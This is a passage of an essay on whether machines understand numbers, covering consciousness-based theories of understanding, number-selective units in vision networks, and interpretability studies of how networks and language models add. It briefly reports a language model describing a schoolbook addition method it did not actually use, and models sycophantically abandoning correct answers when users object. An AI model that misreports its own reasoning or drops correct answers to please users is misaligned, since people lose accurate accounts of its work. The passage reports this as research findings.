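The calculator can therefore produce sums that nobody stored in it, but it can't produce the procedure it uses. Its designers supplied that, just as experts supplied the sums to the machines in the story. Most people didn't invent column addition either, so having been taught a method can't by itself rule out understanding. The second child, though, can explain the method and change it when the problem changes.

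Rapaport thinks that a program could do this too. He denies that Cal knows what adding is, what the number 1 is, or how that number is related to the numeral "1". He thinks Cal lacks a full theory of arithmetic, and that supplying this theory, along with enough other mental abilities, could turn mere calculating into thinking in the maximal sense. He acknowledges that some philosophers believe no number of extra abilities would be enough, and remarks that people came to think in this sense by gaining abilities in the same way.

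## Whether understanding requires consciousness

Philosophers who think that adding abilities to a calculating machine could never make it understand often say that it lacks consciousness. In their view, understanding something requires that there be something it is like to understand it, just as there is something it is like to have a toothache but presumably not to be a pane of glass. The phrase "what it is like" became common after Thomas Nagel's 1974 article about bats, although, as McLaughlin notes in *On the Problem of Consciousness*, Iris Murdoch and Timothy Sprigge had used it earlier.

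The claim that understanding requires consciousness could mean that every act of understanding must be conscious. It could also mean, less strictly, that only a being that can have experiences understands anything, even if it isn't always thinking about what it understands. The less strict reading is easier to believe, because a person in dreamless sleep still knows that 5 + 7 = 12.

### Beliefs in a sleeping brain

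Searle defends a looser version in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He holds that an unconscious state is about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. He starts from the fact that people think of things in particular ways. A man who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O. A child can think of five as the number of fingers on her hand without thinking of it as half of ten. Searle argues that facts about nerve cells and behaviour can't settle which way someone is thinking of a thing, and that only conscious thought makes the difference real for the thinker. He concludes that an unconscious belief gets its definite content from the conscious thought it could produce. The decoder's code 0101 can't produce a conscious thought, so by this standard it isn't about five.

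In *Mental Reality*, the British philosopher Galen Strawson compares a sleeping man called Louis to a compact disc of a Beethoven quartet. There is no music in the room while the disc is on the shelf, and a different machine could use the same disc to drive a light show. Similarly, he suggests, Louis believes that water is wet, but nothing in his sleeping brain is about water. Strawson calls this an intuition and doesn't claim to have proved it.

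In a later paper, *Real Intentionality v.2*, Strawson imagines a robot without experience that collects purple pyramids. Its internal state has a long chain of causes, including the pyramid, the light it reflects and the signals from the camera. The robot's behaviour doesn't determine which of these the state is about. Engineers could train it in a simulator, where it receives the signals but there are no pyramids, and then move it to a real room. Strawson denies that the move could make its states any more about pyramids than about signals. The recogniser has the same problem, since its label "5" depends on a camera signal, some light, five lit bars and perhaps a number of parking spaces.

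A woman's thought about a moose called Mandy also has many causes, including light waves, but it is about Mandy. Strawson thinks this is because her experience includes taking it to be an experience of a certain animal. He accepts that experience isn't enough by itself. If a man had never had any contact with Mandy, but a freak event in his brain gave him exactly the same experience, his thought would not be about her.

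But taking an experience to be of an animal already seems to be a way of thinking about an animal. If so, Strawson's explanation assumes what he was trying to explain, like Dretske's recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient. Strawson replies that taking the experience this way is part of what the experience is like. Someone who doubts that experiences can have such definite contents has little reason to accept this.

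### The same broadcast, heard by two people

Strawson's best-known example makes it plausible that experience can include more than sights and sounds. As *The Nature of Cognitive Phenomenology* retells it, Jack, who speaks only English, and Jacques, who speaks only French, listen to the same news broadcast in French. They hear the same sounds, but Jacques has a very different experience because he understands the broadcast. Strawson calls what Jack lacks *understanding-experience*.

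One objection is that the difference is sensory. Jacques can hear where one word ends and the next begins, and the news may bring pictures to his mind or make him anxious. A better example for Strawson is a sentence such as "The boy the man the girl saw chased fled." It sounds like nonsense until the listener works out that the girl saw the man, the man chased the boy, and the boy fled. The words haven't changed, but the listener may now stress them differently in his head.

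*The Nature of Cognitive Phenomenology* also mentions studies in which people reported having thoughts without words or images. The philosopher Peter Carruthers suspects that such people are unknowingly inferring their thoughts from their behaviour and other experiences. This may be true of some reports, but sometimes people seem to have nothing to infer their thoughts from.

Even if Jacques has a special experience of understanding, the example doesn't show that he needs it to understand the broadcast. Suppose Jack heard only noise but could somehow answer every question about the news, in French, and act sensibly on what it reported. Searle would say that Jack still didn't understand the broadcast, since his position is close to that of the man in the Chinese Room. Others would say that he understood it in an unusual way. The original example doesn't show who is right, because in it Jack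 lacks both the experience and the ability to answer questions or act on the news.

### Grasping 1.3 million

In *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget tries to separate the ability to draw inferences from conscious experience. He describes twelve-year-old Tara, who reads that the sun's volume is 1.3 million times the earth's. She believes it and is good enough at mathematics to reason about it well, but she first appreciates the difference when she finds a scale drawing of the sun and the earth. Bourget argues that her ability to draw inferences has hardly changed, so she must have gained an experience. In his view, grasping something means having it in consciousness.

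He means that the size difference itself is now part of Tara's experience, at least roughly. He doesn't mean that she has an "aha!" feeling, which people can have even when they have understood nothing.

Her abilities may not stay the same, though. After seeing the drawing, Tara can probably tell at a glance that a poster showing the sun ten times as wide as the earth is badly wrong. Before, she would have had to work out that a volume ratio of 1.3 million means a sun about 109 times as wide. Bourget also doubts that people can experience so precise a ratio, so he credits Tara with only a partial grasp of it. His theory then seems to imply, awkwardly, that an astronomer who can do every calculation involving 1.3 million has only a partial grasp of it too. The drawing may instead give people one kind of understanding and the calculations another.

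### Tononi's photodiode

If understanding requires consciousness, it would help to know which machines are conscious. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed a way to calculate this, called *integrated information theory*. He introduces it by comparing a person with a photodiode, a simple light sensor, in front of a screen that is sometimes lit and sometimes dark. Both can correctly signal whether the screen is lit. The photodiode has two possible states, so it provides log₂(2) = 1 bit of information. But the person sees light and darkness, while Tononi thinks the photodiode experiences neither.

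Tononi explains the difference partly by the number of alternatives each rules out. When the person sees a dark screen, her brain rules out a red screen, a blue one and every frame of every film. The photodiode rules out only one other state, and nothing in it makes its state a response to light rather than to heat or noise.

But a large number of alternatives isn't enough. A camera chip with a million photodiodes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or a million bits, but cutting it into a million separate sensors would make no difference to what each one does. Tononi therefore identifies the amount of consciousness in a system with Φ (phi), the amount of information the system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately.

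The display distinguishes more states than the photodiode does. If all ten digits are equally likely, each provides log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits of information. But the display's Φ is zero. In the version of the theory that Tononi and his colleagues published in 2014, Φ measures the difference made by dividing a system in two and blocking one part's influence on the other, using the division that makes the least difference. If the bars are one part and everything else is the other, blocking the bars' influence on the rest changes nothing, because signals run only from the code through the gates to the bars.

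The same holds for any circuit without feedback, so a one-way recogniser that could identify a million kinds of object would still score zero.

Some decoder chips contain a latch, a small memory that keeps the last digit on the panel after the input has gone. A latch can be as simple as two gates that feed their outputs to each other. By Tononi's theory, this feedback loop could have a tiny amount of experience, although the chip understands five no better than it would without the latch. Tononi said in 2008 that even a photodiode has one bit of consciousness, so what the theory implies about very simple devices depends on which version one uses.

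The main criticism of the theory is that it implies the wrong systems are conscious. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large, regular network of simple logic gates can have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a network would be conscious, but Aaronson thought this implication refuted the theory. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues objected that for any network with feedback, one can build a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. According to the theory, only the network with feedback would be conscious, though no test of behaviour could tell the two apart. The theory's defenders reply that the networks' wiring is also evidence.

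Experiments have given the theory mixed support. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of the theory and of its rival, global workspace theory, published a test of predictions they had agreed on beforehand. The team recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. Areas at the back of the brain carried information about what people saw, as Tononi's theory predicts, but the team did not find the lasting synchrony between these areas that the theory also predicts. Some of the rival theory's predictions failed too. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, so the experiment tested the theory's claims about brain areas. It gives almost no support to the claim that a circuit without feedback has no experience. The display's score of zero follows from how Φ is defined. A better reason to think the display has no experience is that nothing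 about it suggests that it does.

### Hauser's other minds reply

Hauser thinks consciousness is the wrong test of whether something thinks. In his exchange with Rapaport, he answers the objection that there is nothing it is like to be Cal much as he answers the one about free will. He argues that a person can observe only her own consciousness, so if it were the test, she ought to doubt that anyone else thinks. She doesn't, and shouldn't, so consciousness can't be the test she is using. It would be unfair to apply that test only to machines.

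Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, similarly argues that two of Harnad's claims are incompatible. Harnad wants to test machines on their ability to handle objects as well as words, but he also says that no test of behaviour gives even probable grounds for crediting something with thought, because only private experience is evidence of consciousness.

His argument works against people who claim to *see* that a machine lacks understanding. It works less well against the claim that understanding consists partly in consciousness. For centuries people identified gold by its colour and weight, but what makes something gold is its atomic structure. People might likewise judge understanding by what someone says and does, even if it depends on something they can't observe. When a person judges whether other people understand, she can also consider that they have brains like hers and began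 life as she did. She can apply the same standard to Cal and get a different answer, because Cal lacks these similarities. The standard gives no clear answer for a machine that behaves just as people do but is built quite differently.

Rapaport accepts Hauser's reply but adds a case that shows why people keep bringing up consciousness. Suppose someone never learned to add but can follow instructions for pressing a calculator's keys. Rapaport thinks she is adding, although she could truthfully say that she doesn't know how.

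### Comparing numbers without seeing them

People also process information competently without being aware of it. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain have *blindsight*. They say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet when asked to guess what is there, they do much better than chance. Strawson discusses an idealised version, a being that can sort circles from squares by sight without any visual experience. He also mentions the common experience of returning from a holiday and finding that one can see the answer to a problem one had been stuck on.

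In 1998, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues published an experiment closer to the question about "5". Participants pressed a key to indicate whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Just before each number, another one appeared for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, too briefly for them to notice it. Participants answered faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one. Naccache and Dehaene later found the same effect with hidden numbers that the participants had never classified, which suggests that something in the brain was comparing quantities and that participants had not merely learned to associate certain shapes with certain keys.

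This is good evidence against the strict claim that every use of a number's meaning must be conscious. It is not evidence against the looser claim, since all the participants were conscious people who had learned their numbers in the ordinary way. A defender of Searle can say that the unconscious comparison is about numbers only because it took place in someone who can think about numbers consciously.

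Some philosophers define understanding in terms of ability, without mentioning experience. Bourget names Stephen Grimm, Daniel Wilkenfeld and Alison Hills as defenders of views like this. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a number series makes such views attractive. Someone watches another person write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says "Now I can go on!" The gaps between the numbers grow by two each time, so he has understood if he writes 41 next, but not if he writes 30, even if he had a flash of insight. If he writes 41, 55 and 71 and explains the rule, but says he felt nothing in particular, hardly anyone would conclude that he didn't understand the series.

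The example shows that understanding requires no special feeling, but the person in it is still conscious, whatever he felt about the series. A machine that continued the series and explained the rule might have no experiences at all. An ability theorist would say that it understands and Strawson would say that it doesn't, though they could agree about everything the machine does. The ability theorist's definition is more useful to anyone who wants to know what the machine can be trusted with, since its experiences, if it has any, won't affect whether the next number is right.

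### Whether it would matter to the machine

Experience matters much more to how people ought to treat a machine. Strawson calls the line between beings with experience and beings without it one of "supreme moral importance". Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving confusion about consciousness* says that anyone who wants to reduce suffering has to decide which beings, perhaps including digital ones, have conscious emotions. Strawson thinks there is a fact about whether any given being has experiences, even if nobody can discover it, whereas Reducing Suffering treats consciousness as a category that people define. On that view, asking whether a digital mind is really conscious is like asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table.

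A being can have experiences that matter without understanding much. A newborn baby doesn't know what "5" stands for, but it would be wrong to hurt her. So proving that a machine understood nothing about five would not settle whether it could suffer. There is no reason to think that the display can suffer, but that conclusion doesn't depend on whether it understands numbers.

Having experiences doesn't guarantee understanding either, since Jack hears the French news without understanding it. On Searle's or Strawson's view, a lack of experience would rule out understanding, but an ability theorist would not draw that conclusion.

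What would follow if a machine did understand also depends on the account of understanding. On an ability account, the machine might understand all of arithmetic and have no more experience than the display does. On Strawson's account, it would have to be capable of experience, but not necessarily of suffering. Strawson imagines "Weather Watchers", conscious beings that observe and think but can't act to protect or benefit themselves. If such a being also had no feelings about anything it observed, it is hard to say what anyone could do that would be bad for it.

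His account doesn't offer an easy way to tell from correct arithmetic whether a machine has feelings, either. If understanding requires consciousness, correct answers alone can't establish that a machine understands, and we would also need separate evidence that it has experiences.

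## What has been found inside networks that handle digits and numbers

A correct answer reveals little about how a machine reached it. The circuit diagram explains how the display and the calculator work, because someone designed every gate. A neural network has no such diagram. It consists of thousands or billions of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from other units and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until most outputs are right, and researchers then have to find out what the weights do. They have learned most about small networks that add, and less about networks that read digits or count.

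### What digit classifiers respond to

In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that a network can confidently label an image as a digit when people see no digit in it. Their network misread fewer than 1% of MNIST's handwritten digits. They generated random images, kept the ones that the network labelled most confidently, altered them slightly and repeated the process. Within 200 rounds they had images that look like television static to people but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. They then retrained the network with these images under an eleventh label for non-digits, but the same procedure found new images that fooled it. It still did after they had repeated the retraining and search fifteen times.

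The network resembles the two-wire recogniser that outputs "5" for an unplugged panel. Both assign one of a few labels to every possible input, but people checked those labels only for inputs that real digits produce.

Even with real digits, a network may use something other than their shape. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues tested this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by training a network to separate low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the pictures, so that shape could give at most 75% correct answers. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one half of the training pictures and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test pictures.

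An ordinary network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A machine that looked only at colour would have scored 85% and 10%, so the network was relying mostly on colour. When the pictures were grey, the same kind of network scored about 73% in the test, close to the best possible score using shape alone. It could learn shapes, but training on the coloured pictures favoured colour because colour was the more reliable clue there.

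Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does It Look There?*, studied which parts of a digit a network uses as it learns to read MNIST. They saved copies of the network at regular intervals during training and sorted small regions of the images into 32 recurring patterns, such as a corner or a piece of a stroke. For each interval, they calculated which patterns had gained influence as the network became more confident of a digit.

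The network learned to tell 7 from 6 by the horizontal stroke near the top and the diagonal one lower down, since a 6 has neither. It used a corner at the centre right to tell 7 from 2, though a few 2s have that corner too. It learned to tell 7 from 1 and 9 only later, because those digits share more parts with 7.

Li and colleagues then retrained the network from scratch with the images in a different order. This time it began separating 7 from 2 by a dot near the top, came to depend on a pattern that both digits share, and mistook more 7s for 2s. On a seven-bar panel, "2" and "7" differ in four bars, and a recogniser could tell them apart by any one of the four. Similarly, a network trained on handwriting can use different features to separate the digits, and the order of its training images can determine which ones it uses.

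To check whether the shared pattern mattered, Li and colleagues trained the network for one more round without the images that contained it. Over five attempts, the network confused 2 and 7 an average of 9.8 times, compared with 14.8 after a round with all the images. This result is only modest evidence that the pattern mattered, because leaving out those images also changes the mix of handwriting the network learns from. Li and colleagues claim to have found the patterns responsible for the network's behaviour, but not to have established causes.

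Still, this network represents more of the figure than a recogniser with two wires does, since it responds to several strokes and weighs them against each other. Nothing in the study suggests that it has any information about the number seven beyond the shape of the "7".

### Units that respond to how many

Researchers at Debrecen trained their dot networks to label quantities. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), a group in Tübingen, reported that a network could become sensitive to quantity without such training. They trained a network to name the main object in each of 1.2 million photographs. They then removed the part that chooses the name and showed the rest of the network 336 pictures, each showing one to thirty dots.

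The pictures came in three sets, to distinguish units that responded to number from units that responded to other visual features. One set had dots of random size and spacing. Another kept the total area and density of the dots constant, and the third used various shapes arranged to have the same overall outline. A unit counted as number-selective if its response varied with the number of items but not detectably with the set.

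Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. Each responded most to one number and progressively less to numbers further from it. For example, a unit that responded most to four responded less to eight and even less to twenty. Many more units responded most to one (1,110) than to twenty (24). Nasr and colleagues had found nearly the same pattern in single neurons in monkeys.

Popular accounts went further, as when Stanton wrote in *AI develops human-like number sense* that the network had realised four apples are like four cats because both are four. The number test used dots and simple shapes, not pictures of apples or cats.

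Sceptics replied that the researchers had read the number sense into the network. Mind Matters' *Did an AI Really Learn Human-like Number Sense?* quotes the analyst Jonathan Bartlett, who thought they had "imposed" it by comparing the units' activity with numbers, a comparison the network itself never made. The engineer Brendan Dixon compared the result to painting a target around an arrow after it has landed. The site belongs to a centre that campaigns for human exceptionalism. Bartlett was right that the network did not use the numbers, though he wrongly said that the test used only dots.

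Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the original test used only seven pictures for each combination of number and set. When they repeated it with 20 pictures per combination, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. They also found that 12.8% of the units in an untrained network with random weights passed the original test. They concluded that the number sense was an illusion produced by too little data.

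That conclusion seems too strong. With the threshold that the Tübingen group used, chance alone would produce roughly 376 selective units, about a tenth of the number they found. The fall may also result from the definition of a selective unit, which excludes any unit whose response differs detectably between the sets. With more pictures, smaller differences become detectable. So the units probably respond to number and also, slightly, to size, density or shape, which weakens the claim that they represent number in the abstract.

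Training can improve a network's result on the stricter test. Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to label quantities, and about 60% of its units remained selective with 100 pictures per combination. It correctly labeled about 95.6% of new pictures like those in its training. When the items varied 50% more in size, its score fell to 64.2%, and most of the errors were on quantities above four.

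The result from the random network is harder to dismiss, because other groups have found the same thing. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.7% of units were number-selective in untrained networks and 5.7% in networks trained on photographs. The experimenters could tell which of two pictures had more dots with 84.5% accuracy using the untrained networks and 85.4% using the trained ones. If random weights do almost as well as trained ones, finding these units is not evidence that a network has learned anything about number.

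Cho and colleagues found that training did matter on a harder task, which was to choose which of two pictures of black and white dots had the larger *share* of white ones. In the difficult pairs, that picture had fewer white dots, so choosing by count gave the wrong answer. Young children do no better than chance on a similar task. The untrained network also scored about chance, at 49.9%, while the trained one reached 60.6%. A network trained on pictures of pure noise scored even higher on the difficult pairs, at 72.5%, but only 52.3% on the easy ones, where count and share agreed. Cho and colleagues can't explain why.

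Learning to recognise objects thus seems to separate two quantities that a random network mixes together, although the network is never explicitly taught either one. This is evidence that the trained network represents quantity, but only crudely.

### Decoding a number and using it

None of these object-naming networks output a number. The experimenters trained a separate program, usually called a *probe* or *decoder*, to read the number from the network's internal activity. Nasr and colleagues fed the activity of their number-selective units into a small extra network and trained it to judge whether two pictures had the same number of dots. They reported that it was correct 81% of the time.

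A probe can find information that the machine never uses. Suppose a recogniser has wires from all seven bars, but its table uses only a, b, e, f and g to label the digit. An electrician who clips a meter to wire d can correctly read whether the bottom bar is lit, but cutting that wire would not change any of the labels.

Cutting the wire is a simple example of an *intervention*. Researchers can intervene on networks in similar ways. They can silence some units and see which outputs get worse, *patch* the network by copying part of its internal state from one run into another, or *steer* it by turning some activity up or down.

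Patching gives the most specific results, and it would work on a calculator. Suppose that while the calculator is adding 3 and 4, someone replaces the stored 0011 with a 0101 copied from another sum. If the panel then shows "9", the calculator was using that store as the first number. If it still shows "7", the calculator wasn't using that store, even though one could easily read a 3 from it.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, adopt a similar standard. They hold that an internal state may not represent a thing just because it occurs whenever the thing comes up, and that the state must also help produce behaviour concerning that thing. Their example is a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that occurs when a text or picture involves the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude,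 raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, it answered that it was the bridge. This is strong evidence that the pattern affects what the model writes about the bridge.

Silencing units in a network doesn't always test whether the network itself uses them. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, found units in their object-naming network that responded most to pictures with no dots. When they silenced these units, recognition of zero got worse, while silencing the same number of other units had no effect. They concluded that the units were relevant to the network's judgment of zero. But the judgment came from a separate classifier that they had trained on the activity of the number-selective units. The result shows that this classifier relied on the silenced units, but not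 that the network used them to name objects.

Zero raises a further problem, because a picture with no dots is also completely dark. The control pictures kept the average brightness constant for one to four dots, but this can't be done for zero because an empty picture has no dots to brighten. Nasr and Nieder can point out that the units responded more to one dot than to two and more to two than to three, which a detector of total darkness would not be expected to do.

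Cho and colleagues changed the internal states of twelve trained networks so that the directions in which number and share varied were further apart or closer together. Their tests, like the earlier ones, measured what experimenters could read from the networks. The decoders read both quantities about as accurately as before, but when the directions were closer together, removing the variation in one quantity impaired the reading of the other more. Decoders can therefore read a number equally accurately from two networks even though the number is much more entangled with something else in one of them.

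### Models that have to say how many

Vision-language models are language models that also accept pictures. They make a better test because they can answer with a number when asked how many things a picture contains.

In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models with publicly available weights how many items appeared in each of 10,800 artificial pictures of apples, butterflies, human figures or plain dots. The models chose each answer from twelve numbers between 1 and 100, so guessing would have been right about 8% of the time. The weakest model got 16% right and the strongest 84%. Reading digits is much easier for a network. An ordinary classifier that Li and colleagues trained, going through the training images only a few times, labelled over 98% of handwritten digits correctly.

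The four best models were right 95% of the time for up to four objects, 86% for five to twenty, and 52% for more than twenty. The largest answer choices were 46, 74 and 100, so a rough estimate would often have been enough. The weaker models mostly repeated the same few answers whatever the picture showed.

These models apparently do represent the quantity. Fu and colleagues could decode the number of objects from an early stage of the part that processes the picture, in strong and weak models alike. In the later part, which produces words, the number became clearer on its way to the answer in the strong models but faded in the weak ones. Fu and colleagues say that this evidence is correlational, so it leaves open whether the models were using the signal that the probe found.

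*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence, because in its main test the model itself had to use the quantity. The model had learned to name visual quantities only up to 49, and when pictures contained 50 to 99 objects, it never gave the right number. But it picked the larger of two such quantities correctly more than 70% of the time, and it could match a picture of 75 stones to a string of 75 characters.

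The little girl with the crackers had the number words but couldn't yet connect them to quantities. This model had nearly the opposite problem, since it could compare quantities that it couldn't name. If a number word is supposed to stand for a quantity, both lacked the connection between the word and the quantity.

Leading commercial models make counting mistakes too. *HoloCount* (2026) reports that current models have trouble with small numbers of objects and are too easily swayed by the expectations a question's wording creates. It gives examples of errors by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in every part of its test.

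The worst results come from puzzles that require looking at a picture repeatedly and keeping track of what one has already seen. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 of them, many of which involve counting. In July 2026 the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved nine, while three people solved 96.1% on average. The people solved all five puzzles that involve counting tangled loops, and the models solved none. There are only five puzzles of each kind, chosen to be hard for machines, and newer models may already do better. But GPT-5.5 solved two of the 85 without seeing the pictures, so not all nine of its correct answers are evidence that it used them.

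Estimating at a glance that there are about forty things is different from counting them one by one. The egg counter counts one by one, since the eggs pass its beam in turn. A model that takes in a whole photograph at once does not process the objects one at a time unless it learns to. The poor results of such models on tangled loops fit the idea that they mostly estimate.

### Addition on a circle

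Researchers understand one kind of network almost as well as the engineer understands the adder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add modulo 113. It does what the one-digit adder does, but wraps round at 113 instead of ten. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

At first the network memorized those sums and failed on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get the rest right too. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run. They add that a network usually becomes simpler inside when this happens, as if it had replaced a stored table with a rule.

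Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule. The network treats numbers as angles, which is easiest to see with ten numbers instead of 113. If the digits are spaced 36° apart round a clock face, the digit d sits at 36° × d.

1. The network turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle, which are simply the coordinates of a point on the circle.
2. It multiplies and adds these coordinates to get the point at the sum of the two angles, using the school formulas cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.
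3. It gives every possible answer, at angle γ, the score cos(α + β − γ). The score is 1 if the answer sits exactly at the summed angle, and lower otherwise.
4. It repeats all this with numbers spaced at other angles and adds up the scores.

For 7 + 5, the angles are 252° and 180°. They add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, and the digit at 72° is 2. Wrapping from 9 back to 0 needs no separate step, because a full turn returns to the same point on the circle.

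The last step is needed because the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well. On the ten-digit circle, 1 and 3 are only 36° away from 2, so each gets 0.81. With 113 numbers, the nearest wrong answers on any one circle would get 0.998, and a small error could put one of them ahead. Spacing consecutive digits 108° apart puts different digits next to each other, so different wrong answers score nearly as high.

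| Possible answer to 7 + 5 | Score, 36° apart | Score, 108° apart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 6 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| 8 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 9 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The right answer now leads by 1.5 instead of 0.19. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five different spacings.

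Nobody had programmed circles into the network. To check that it used them, researchers removed the parts of its calculation that belonged to particular spacings. Removing any one of five of these spacings made the network's answers worse, while removing the others did no harm. A probe alone can't provide this evidence, and the answers here came from the network itself rather than from an attached classifier.

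The 108° circle puts each digit where the 36° circle would put the last digit of three times that digit, so it is equivalent to the 3d reading of the one-digit adder. That adder had four readings, but an adder for 113 numbers has 112, because 113 is prime and every multiplier from 1 to 112 works. The network's inputs are 113 arbitrary symbols, and nothing in its training marks one of them as the number one. It has therefore learned only how "5" combines with the other symbols. This is a precise representation of relations between numbers, but the network has never used "5" to count anything.

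Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some networks with a slightly different design also put the numbers on circles, but compute the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The direction of that midpoint still depends on the sum. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because the midpoint is then the centre of the circle and has no direction, so the network needs another circle on which they aren't opposite. Both kinds of network can give the right sums, so telling which method a network uses requires looking inside it.

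### How language models add

Language models have far more units than these small networks, and they learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark nevertheless report finding circles in three language models that were adding numbers below 100.

A circle that repeats every ten numbers puts 5 and 15 at the same point, so it isn't enough for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap round. The models' states also vary along a line with the number's size. Combining the line with a circle gives a helix, the shape of a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each number by its position on the line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle for 2 separates odd from even, and the circle for 10 gives the last digit. The line has one coordinate and each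 circle has two, so this describes a state that has thousands of coordinates with nine.

They tested the description by patching, which meant replacing the model's own state for a number with the one the helix predicted. This restored much of the real state's effect on the answer, so the model uses at least a good part of what the helix describes. They think the model turns the two helices into a helix for the sum by a method like the one Nanda and colleagues found, but they could not isolate that step.

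*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get about 92. The other deals only with the last digits, and contains a unit of activity for "ends in 6, plus ends in 9", which leads to "ends in 5". The paths meet near the output, and the model answers 95.

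The network needs both paths to find the sum, and no part of the process resembles carrying a 1. If the approximate path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, exactly one of them ends in 5, so the path that finds the last digit picks out the right one.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They suggest that it learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but learned to do them separately, because no text records the method it uses. Its explanation is a correct way to add the numbers, but poor evidence of what happened inside the model. This mismatch applies to answers a model gives straight away. If it first writes out the columns, each line becomes part of the input for the next, and the written method can help produce the answer.

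The activity for "ends in 6, plus ends in 9" also appeared in text with no plus sign. In one example, the model had to predict the year a journal volume came out, which depends on the year the journal started and the volume number. The last digits to combine were 9 and 6. Because the model uses the same component for a sum and a citation, the component is more than a stored answer to "36 + 59 =". It is also quite different from the recogniser's label "5", which is not used in any further computation.

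Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues describe a less orderly process in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025). They looked at individual units in another model and found many that each respond to a simple pattern in a sum, such as a result within a certain range. They call this collection a bag of heuristics, because no single procedure carries out the whole calculation. That needn't contradict the other findings, since a unit that responds to results in a certain range would be useful on the approximate path, and one that responds to a last digit would be useful on the other. People disagree about whether so many partial rules together count as a method.

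These findings come from a few models, most of them small and none recent. Lindsey and colleagues say their technique gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the evidence is better for the sums that researchers have traced than for counting, because changing the models' internal states changed their own answers. It supports the view that the models represent how numbers are related, including their rough size and last digits.

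The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also show how such a method can be general and still fall short of the column addition a child learns. For two-digit numbers, the approximate path has to be right to within about five. The same margin would apply to eight-digit numbers, where it means an accuracy of roughly one part in ten million, and the last digit would help no more than before. Column addition does not need such accuracy because it handles every column the same way.

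## Whether language models understand what their symbols represent

A language model can do much more with "five" than add it to other numbers. Told that a box for six eggs holds five, a current model can draw the same conclusions as a human reader, such as that one egg is missing. It can apply "five" to floors, Tuesdays or guests, and it can redo a sum in base 8 and explain why the carried 1 now stands for eight.

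The objection that nothing follows from the recogniser's "5" mostly doesn't apply to a language model. The model's "five" has consequences, at least in words, and it fits into almost any sentence, as Evans's constraint requires. Brandom also expects a speaker to stand by a claim or take it back for a reason, and models do less well at this. A model will correct a miscount when a user points one out, but it may also give up a right answer because the user objects. In their interdisciplinary survey *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues mention this tendency to agree with users, called sycophancy, as one reason conversation can mislead people about what a machine understands.

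The other objections don't depend on how much a machine can infer. A model that learned only from text has processed many sentences about five eggs but has never encountered an egg. Its words may have meaning only for the people who wrote the text and those who read the answers. Good answers also don't show that the model has experiences.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between a language's form (its marks or sounds) and what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only form, so in their view no amount of it could teach a machine that relation.

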